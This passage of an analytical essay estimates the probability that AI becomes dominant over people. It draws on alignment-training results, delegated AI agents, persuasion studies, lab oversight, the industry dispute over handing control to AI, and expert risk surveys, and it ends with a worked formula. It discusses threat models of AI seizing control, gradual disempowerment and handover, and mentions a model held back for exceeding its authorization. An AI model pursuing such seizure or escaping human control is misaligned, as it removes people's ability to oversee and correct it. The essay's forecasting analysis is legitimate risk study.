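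Other kinds of training worked better. Anthropic trained models on documents about the character it wants Claude to have, stories in which AIs behave admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical problem. All three improved behaviour even though none resembled the test, and the advice conversations cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Anthropic concluded that it helps to teach a model why one action is better than another. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

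Anthropic has also begun to automate this work. In August 2026 it described a system in which Claude searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps what works, while people mainly judge the results. The system improved scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it tackled, but Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* points out that each score came from that problem's own benchmark. Anthropic's earlier study shows how such a gain can fail to carry over.

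People might stay in charge even if they could not reliably predict what their models would do, for example by keeping the models away from anything important. The chance of finding this much difficulty predicting models in 2026 might be 50% if people stay in charge and 75% if AI becomes dominant. That ratio of 1.5 would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of AI dominance to about 27%, which makes this difficulty one of the more informative signs.

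### Decisions people have delegated

People have begun to let AI act for them in daily life. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things without being asked, using whatever accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, his company's rival agent, in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Users can withdraw an agent's access to their accounts. Such products would almost certainly appear whether or not people were going to stay in control, so their appearance doesn't change the probability that AI becomes dominant.

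In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, with physician oversight set to loosen in stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

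Checking only a sample of prescriptions takes doctors less time but finds errors more slowly. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them were wrong, and a doctor checked 20. The doctor would find a wrong one in about 18% of weeks, so on average more than 50 patients would receive a wrong prescription before anyone noticed. That may be tolerable for acne cream, but not for heart drugs. Utah chose the pilot's stages and can end it, but that would be true both under lasting human control and in the early stages of gradual disempowerment. It would be much stronger evidence of disempowerment if a state found a serious fault and kept the AI because it no longer had enough doctors.

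Delegation has gone further at the AI companies. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Writing most of the code doesn't by itself show that Claude is in control. Compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a chip) have long produced nearly all the instructions that computers run, and nobody thinks they are in charge. Who decides what to build matters more. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a critic's list of complaints repeated in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If "leads" means what it seems to, people still direct about three-quarters of those tasks.

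A 90% share of the code is only weak evidence that people will lose control. It would be perhaps 85% likely by now if they were going to stay in charge and 95% likely if they were not, a ratio of 1.1. A rise in the 26% towards 100% would be stronger evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he has also warned against relying too heavily on AI for safety research, because the systems doing it may not be trustworthy.

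Decisions delegated to AI are hardest to reverse when they involve weapons. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). If METR's latest doubling time holds, the tasks that AI can finish will be about a hundred times as long by the end of the two years. But many earlier arms treaties also took decades, so a slow, partial agreement is about equally likely whether or not AI becomes dominant.

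### Persuasion and pay

AI could also weaken people's control by changing what they want. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Secret persuasion worked much less well. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade. One point could still decide a close election if a company steered nearly every voter's assistant in the same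 direction.

In both studies, researchers chose what the AI would argue for, as a party or an advertiser would. Persuasive AI is therefore a tool that some people could use on others, and it is about as likely to exist if people keep control (say, 90%) as if they lose it (95%). It would be much more worrying if chatbots argued for views that no one had given them, especially about how much freedom AI should have.

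Gradual disempowerment should also show up in workers' share of income, since it begins when firms need fewer workers. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The full-year share is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. This measure excludes self-employed people's earnings, which partly explains why it is lower than the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite for labour as a whole.

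AI is only one possible cause of the fall in labor's share of income. The share was about 58% in 1970 and had fallen a long way before chatbots were widely used. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms with few employees. The AI boom can also lower the share without replacing any workers, because the companies that sell chips earn enormous profits. If machines were already doing a large part of people's work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

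After a long decline, a small drop took the share below half. A share below half might be 60% likely if people stay in charge and 70% likely if AI becomes dominant, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. A steep fall together with a surge in output per hour would be harder to explain without AI.

### Who can stop the machines

People can still stop an individual model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

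Stopping the whole field is harder. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Mowshowitz repeats a list of complaints, one of which is that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable.

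In this case, people fail to agree because they are competing with each other, not because an AI is preventing them. But they may eventually lose control if using it would put them at too great a disadvantage.

Outside assessors have gained closer access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, comparing them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Redactions can still keep important evidence from the public, as when Anthropic blacked out most of the best evidence in METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

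Some insiders doubt that the companies can police themselves. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post quoted by CBS News that the companies "can't even align or control their AIs today", and that if they succeeded, superintelligent machines would obey "a tiny handful of people". Humans would still be dominant in that case, though the concentration of power would be terrible.

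Withheld models and resident assessors are signs of working control. They are perhaps 85% likely if people keep control and 65% likely if they lose it. Companies' inability to slow down on their own suggests the opposite, since it is perhaps 60% likely if people keep control and 80% likely if they lose it. The first observation multiplies the odds of losing control by about 0.76 and the second by about 1.33, so together they leave the odds almost unchanged.

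### The dispute over handover

In November 2026, leaders of the AI industry argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligence. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it means "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future".

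On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei agreed that humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Axios cited people familiar with internal discussions. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had always championed human oversight and that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve it.

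In a post quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". He compared rule by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up legitimate government or the right to rule themselves in exchange for efficiency or safety. He distinguished AI that governs from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products".

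Amodei's earlier remarks explain some of the suspicion. In February he told *The New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, *The Straits Times* reports. That could fit his distinction, since a machine that performs an operation does not govern anyone. His late 2024 prediction that AI systems would become "the leaders" and give orders to people as well as to other AIs is harder to reconcile with it, though he may not have wanted what he predicted.

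These statements were easy to make, and the speakers had commercial reasons to make them. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's competitors privately worry that talk of ceding control will intensify political opposition to AI. If the competitors are right, a government that proposed an open handover would face strong resistance, which slightly favours lasting human control. These leaders would be about 95% likely to publicly reject ceding control if people were going to stay in charge, and 85% likely if AI were going to become dominant, since AI could still gain control by seizure or gradual displacement.

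The executives also differed less in practice than their quarrel suggests. Amodei said Anthropic automates tasks much as other companies do, and he wants governments, companies, individuals and society to share the decisions about how much AI may do unsupervised. Under that arrangement, no one would be responsible for the total power people had handed to AI.

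## What expert surveys say

No major survey has asked researchers which kind of intelligence will end up in charge of humanity's future. The closest question comes from a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

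Later pollsters have asked about pieces of the subject.

| Subject of the question | Part of the estimate it informs | What the answers miss |
|---|---|---|
| When machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Whether people will build machines more capable than themselves | Who controls the machines |
| The chance that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment | Loss of control by seizure or gradual disempowerment | A welcome handover |
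| The chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Very little | A takeover without mass death |
| How much AI will have changed the world by 2040 | How far the change goes | Whether people direct it |
| What worries researchers most about AI | How much they think about losing control | How likely they think it is |

None of these questions mentions aliens, so the answers bear on "AI at all" and not on "AI rather than aliens".

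The survey question about extinction or disempowerment looks closest to a question about AI dominance, but the two can have quite different answers. Suppose a researcher gives a 4% chance to machines seizing control, 1% to people wiping themselves out with viruses that AI helped them design, and 10% to people gladly letting AI run things. The researcher should answer 5% to the survey question, which excludes the third outcome because people welcome it. The researcher's probability that AI becomes dominant is 14%, the sum of the first and third outcomes.

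Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One respondent did not count futures in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many human values, "even if AIs and not humans are the ones calling the shots", so this person's estimate left out some futures in which AI is dominant.

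### Dates for human-level machines

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most cited survey, which took place in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents were researchers who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, has conducted four such surveys since 2016.

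Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopted them. Each gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and the 50% date is 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

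Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast gives a 50% chance of this by 2116, which is 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. The two dates should be about the same, because jobs are made of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to differences in how the survey asked the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later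 date. To the extent that both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in survey answers caused only by how the question is asked.

A smaller experiment inside the survey supports the same conclusion. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers reached a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's reached it in 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The first format alone would have produced a date around 2040, and the second a date around 2057.

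AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast date for tasks moved to 2042 and the one for occupations to 2098, so a 56-year gap remains. The answers were more than 18 months old when published and predate nearly all of the progress on long tasks and open mathematical problems.

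Across four surveys, the date for tasks moved from 2061 to 2060, then 2047, then 2042. Forecasters who use evidence well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because their forecast should already reflect any revision they can foresee. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only mild evidence that the researchers updated too slowly. The date for occupations moved later, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, before it fell.

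### A panel that answers every month

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065.

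The experts gave a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not an even chance. Interpolating between their figures for 2050 and 2065 puts the 50% point at around 2057. That is 15 years later than AI Impacts' latest date, although the panel's definition is much easier to meet. It covers only non-physical work, and the AI may cost up to five times as much as a person. The difference could come from the panel's economists and policy researchers or from the wording, and the surveys are not enough to tell which.

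An early question to the panel described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average answer of 23% for "rapid" as a 23% probability. A predicted vote share is different from a probability, since someone certain that AI would end up exactly midway between "moderate" and "rapid" might predict a 50% vote for "rapid". The institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP* after critics, including a blogger called titotal, pointed this out.

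Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario described fast progress. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists had no option for less progress. One of the report's writers answered that "best matching" covered slower worlds too, and that no short list of scenarios can include everything. The later question about general intelligence avoids the first problem because it is about the probability of a majority vote, but it still measures what panellists will agree to call AGI.

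Another of the panel's questions comes closer to measuring expectations of AI dominance than any other recent one. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for the importance of technologies, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. In spring 2026 experts gave on average an 11% chance that AI's effect on society would reach level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. But the scale measures only how much a technology changes the world. AI could change the world as much as humans did while people still decided how it was used, so someone who gives level 10 an 11% chance might put the chance of AI dominance by 2040 well below that.

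### The chance of a disaster

*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists three versions of the question about extinction, and each respondent answered one of them.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
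| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers cannot all be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, yet it was given a higher probability than all of the ways together. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The effect is small beside the 69-year gap, and AI Impacts stresses in its *FAQ* that a fourth version of the question, about the long-run impact of human-level machines, also gave a median of 5%.

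The median estimate was about 5%, but a minority of researchers gave very high figures, which pulled the mean up to 16%. The mean is the right number for someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants a single probability, because it is the overall chance they would get by adopting the view of a randomly chosen respondent. In December 2024 the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

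Wording can matter far more than this when the respondents are not specialists. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had college graduates estimate existential risks in two formats. Those who gave a percentage put the median chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. Others gave a chance of "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

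The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, and 1% looks tiny to most of them, so their answers may be too high. A list of rare accidents may pull answers too low. It isn't clear that either figure is the graduates' real opinion, and quite possibly they had none until they were asked. Grace and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, think AI researchers may be less easily swayed because of their training. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

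The panel's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a question about catastrophes in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Deaths are easier to define than disempowerment, but they are a poor guide to dominance because the definition would exclude a bloodless takeover and might include an engineered plague that terrorists released with AI's help.

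### Who answers

AI Impacts invited more than 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 15% of those it reached took part. It paid participants $50 each and kept the subject vague until they had opened the survey, to avoid attracting people who were already worried. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that activists did not dominate the results. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to reply as others, but their views on extremely bad outcomes were much the same. People with over 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried, with 48% giving such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

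Those checks cannot cover the 85% of researchers who did not respond. If their average answer to the main question would have been 5%, the true average for the whole group would be under 7%, compared with 16% among those who responded. If their average would have been 25%, the true average would be nearly 24%.

Some sceptics may have stayed away. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, said he declined to take part after reading the questions because many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view. He objected that some asked people to assume that human-level machines would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey gave no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from groups linked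 to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

Only 10% of those invited to the fourth survey replied. Its organisers think that staff of the leading AI companies, who have seen the unreleased models, are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

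Müller and Bostrom's older survey shows how much the choice of group can matter. In 2012 and 2013 they polled four groups and received 170 replies from about 550 people. The median respondent expected an even chance by 2040 of machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The four groups gave similar dates but differed about what would follow. People at an artificial general intelligence conference hosted by Bostrom's institute gave, on average, a 24% chance that such machines would be an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most cited AI researchers and 6% among members of a Greek professional society. The conference group also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 10% for the Greek society.

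Recent estimates vary even more widely. The first two groups estimated the probability of extinction alone, while most of the others included disempowerment.

| Group | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | No limit | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | By 2100 | 25% |
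| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | No limit | 40–60% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the audience's views before the event. Their answer to nearly the same question was ten times as high as that of AI Impacts' respondents, mostly because people who go to an evening about AI risk already worry about it. They also answered more than two years after AI Impacts' respondents, and their version of the question referred to "unimpeded" AI progress. The poll of 59 safety leaders has the same selection problem in a milder form. People enter the field because they take the danger seriously, and the organisers invited leaders from a fairly small circle. One critic noted that memos widely read before the meeting had argued for some of the priorities the poll found popular.

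Superforecasters give much lower estimates than the worried experts, and debate has not brought the two groups to agreement. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all specialists, predicted a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as elections. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an event that has never happened.

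*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median but is weak support for it. The models' training text very likely included earlier surveys, so their answers are closer to repetitions of those surveys than to 241 new opinions.

### What worries researchers most

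Researchers express much less concern about existential risk when asked open questions. A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, asking what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them and human disempowerment in 1.0%, while another 4.0% mentioned keeping AI under control. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, ahead of misuse and misinformation.

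Karanam takes this result as a correction to headlines about extinction. It does correct the idea that researchers talk of little else, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still name fake news as the biggest worry because it is already happening. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, where respondents rated a list of dangers instead of naming one, 46% thought that powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern.

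The newest poll, conducted by the news site Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, questioned only 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. Nearly two-thirds found it plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Malicious use was again the most common choice for the main danger, at 37.9%.

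The Cybernews respondents expected artificial general intelligence much sooner than respondents to the older surveys did. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The poll's definition required only that AI perform intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, with no condition on cost. Even if the sample had been random, 103 answers would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The poll also came weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030, which may have been on respondents' minds.

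Interviews allow for longer answers but reach even fewer people. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers found explosive growth more believable than academics did. They have seen more of the evidence, but they have also chosen to work where people believe in explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use, in which case outside experts would have to base their forecasts on older models.

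### Named estimates

Individuals give higher figures than most surveys, especially in the autumn of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

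Others avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His statement is more relevant to dominance than the others because it concerns control, not death.

These estimates are hard to compare directly because they cover different time periods. Spread evenly, 70% in three years is a risk of about 33% a year, and 10% in ten years is about 1% a year. The 5% in 100 years that the typical researcher gave in 2023 is about 0.05% a year. The risk would not really be even, since most of it may fall in the few years when people first build machines that they cannot control, but the gap between Williams's estimate and the surveys is far too large for this to explain.

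Small reporting errors can also change the estimates. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction covered "the next decade", but the summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which had just over four years left in September 2026. At an even rate, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

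Journalists rarely quote researchers who put the probability at 0.1%, so published estimates tend to be alarming. Critics also suspect that warnings serve as advertising for powerful products, but that doesn't explain well the warnings from people such as Coxon, who quit their jobs.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described AI rapidly taking over AI research, forecasts dates rather than a probability of disaster. The title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), predicts that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". The update's writers all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

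The group's forecasts have been wide and have changed quickly. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. The new dates rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so they are not independent of the trend data. They are also forecasts of AI's capabilities, not of who will control it.

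### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI have mostly been a little more accurate than their reputation suggests when predicting test results, and less accurate on everything else. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people at the start of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
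| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were mostly young and expected rapid progress. Half thought human-level machines would exist by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like extinction. Their success at forecasting test scores does not support these long-term predictions, because respondents who expected human-level machines later did just as well. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how well machines do real work.

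Experts on the panel have more often guessed too low than too high. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter on the report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the jump amounted to a few more solved problems.

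Experts appear to have underestimated AI progress again in 2026. In April and May, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. By November, METR estimated that AI could complete software tasks that take people about a working week with 50% success. If the task length at 80% success is a quarter of that, or about ten hours, as it is on METR's curve when the slope parameter k is 1, AI has already passed the eight-hour mark.

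Mathematics provides the clearest test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding paper, reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Sarma and colleagues report that the most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter at most 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question about a year later.

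The early proof is evidence about which experts forecast better, though one event cannot show that the 60% forecast was wrong. At a constant hazard rate over 15 years, a 60% chance by 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. The confident experts' forecasts imply about 10%, and the doubtful experts' about 2%. The early proof therefore raises the odds of the confident view against the doubtful one more than fourfold. All three first-year probabilities are low, so the timing surprised nearly everyone.

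The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey got the order of events wrong as well. On average, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. But experts have sometimes expected progress too soon. Respondents in later surveys put 15 of the 18 tasks from AI Impacts' 2016 survey further into the future than the first group had. In Michie's 1972 poll, 17% thought computers would reach adult human intelligence in 20 years, which did not happen.

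So far, the only forecasts anyone can score concern AI abilities, money or opinion. No one can yet score forecasts that people will lose control of AI, because the deadlines, whether within a few years or by 2100, have not passed.

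## Putting the evidence into one estimate

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will become dominant, but forecasters can at least show how they arrived at it. Three parts are enough:

chance that AI is dominant by a given date = A × B × (seizure + gradual disempowerment + handover)

A is the chance that nothing else ends or replaces civilisation first. B is the chance that, if so, AI broadly surpasses people before the date, in practical work and judgment as well as in mathematics. The bracket adds up the chances that AI, having surpassed people, gains control by each of the three routes before the date. A future that mixes two routes counts once, under the route that removed people's last chance to take power back, so the bracket cannot exceed 100%.

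### Two worked estimates

The inputs below are invented. The sceptic mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that external limits on AI will hold. The concerned person thinks, like Kulveit and colleagues, that competition will gradually remove those limits.

| Period up to 2100 | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else ends or supplants civilisation first (A) | 95% | 90% |
| AI surpasses people broadly (B) | 70% | 95% |
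| Seizure | 1% | 20% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 3% | 25% |
| Handover | 1% | 10% |
| **Result: AI becomes dominant** | **3.3%** | **47%** |
| Result: people stay in charge of machines that surpass them | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Result: AI does not surpass people broadly | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| Result: something else comes first | 5% | 10% |

The two answers differ by a factor of 14, and nearly all of the difference comes from the bracket. Adopting the concerned person's figure for B would raise the sceptic's answer from 3.3% to 4.5%, and even certainty that AI will surpass people would raise it only to 4.75%. Adopting the concerned person's figures for the three routes instead would raise it to 37%. If solving the problem of AI's goals cut the probability of seizure to zero, the concerned person's estimate would still be 30%.

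Aliens hardly affect the result. At the naive arrival rate, the chance that they supplant humanity by 2100 is about 1.5 in 100 million, and a rate a thousand times higher would lower the concerned estimate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Nuclear war, engineered disease and altered humans account for nearly all of the 5% or 10% assigned to "something else". Even on the sceptic's figures, AI is about two million times as likely as aliens to become dominant by 2100.

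B and the bracket in the formula both depend on when AI surpasses people. An AI that does so in 2035 has 65 years to gain control before 2100, and one that does so in 2095 has five. Suppose someone thinks the two dates are equally likely, and gives AI a 60% chance of dominance by 2100 if it surpasses people in 2035 and a 10% chance if it does so in 2095. Their bracket is 35%. If new trend data convinced them that 2035 was right, their bracket would rise to 60%, even if their views about control stayed the same.

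### Carlsmith's six premises

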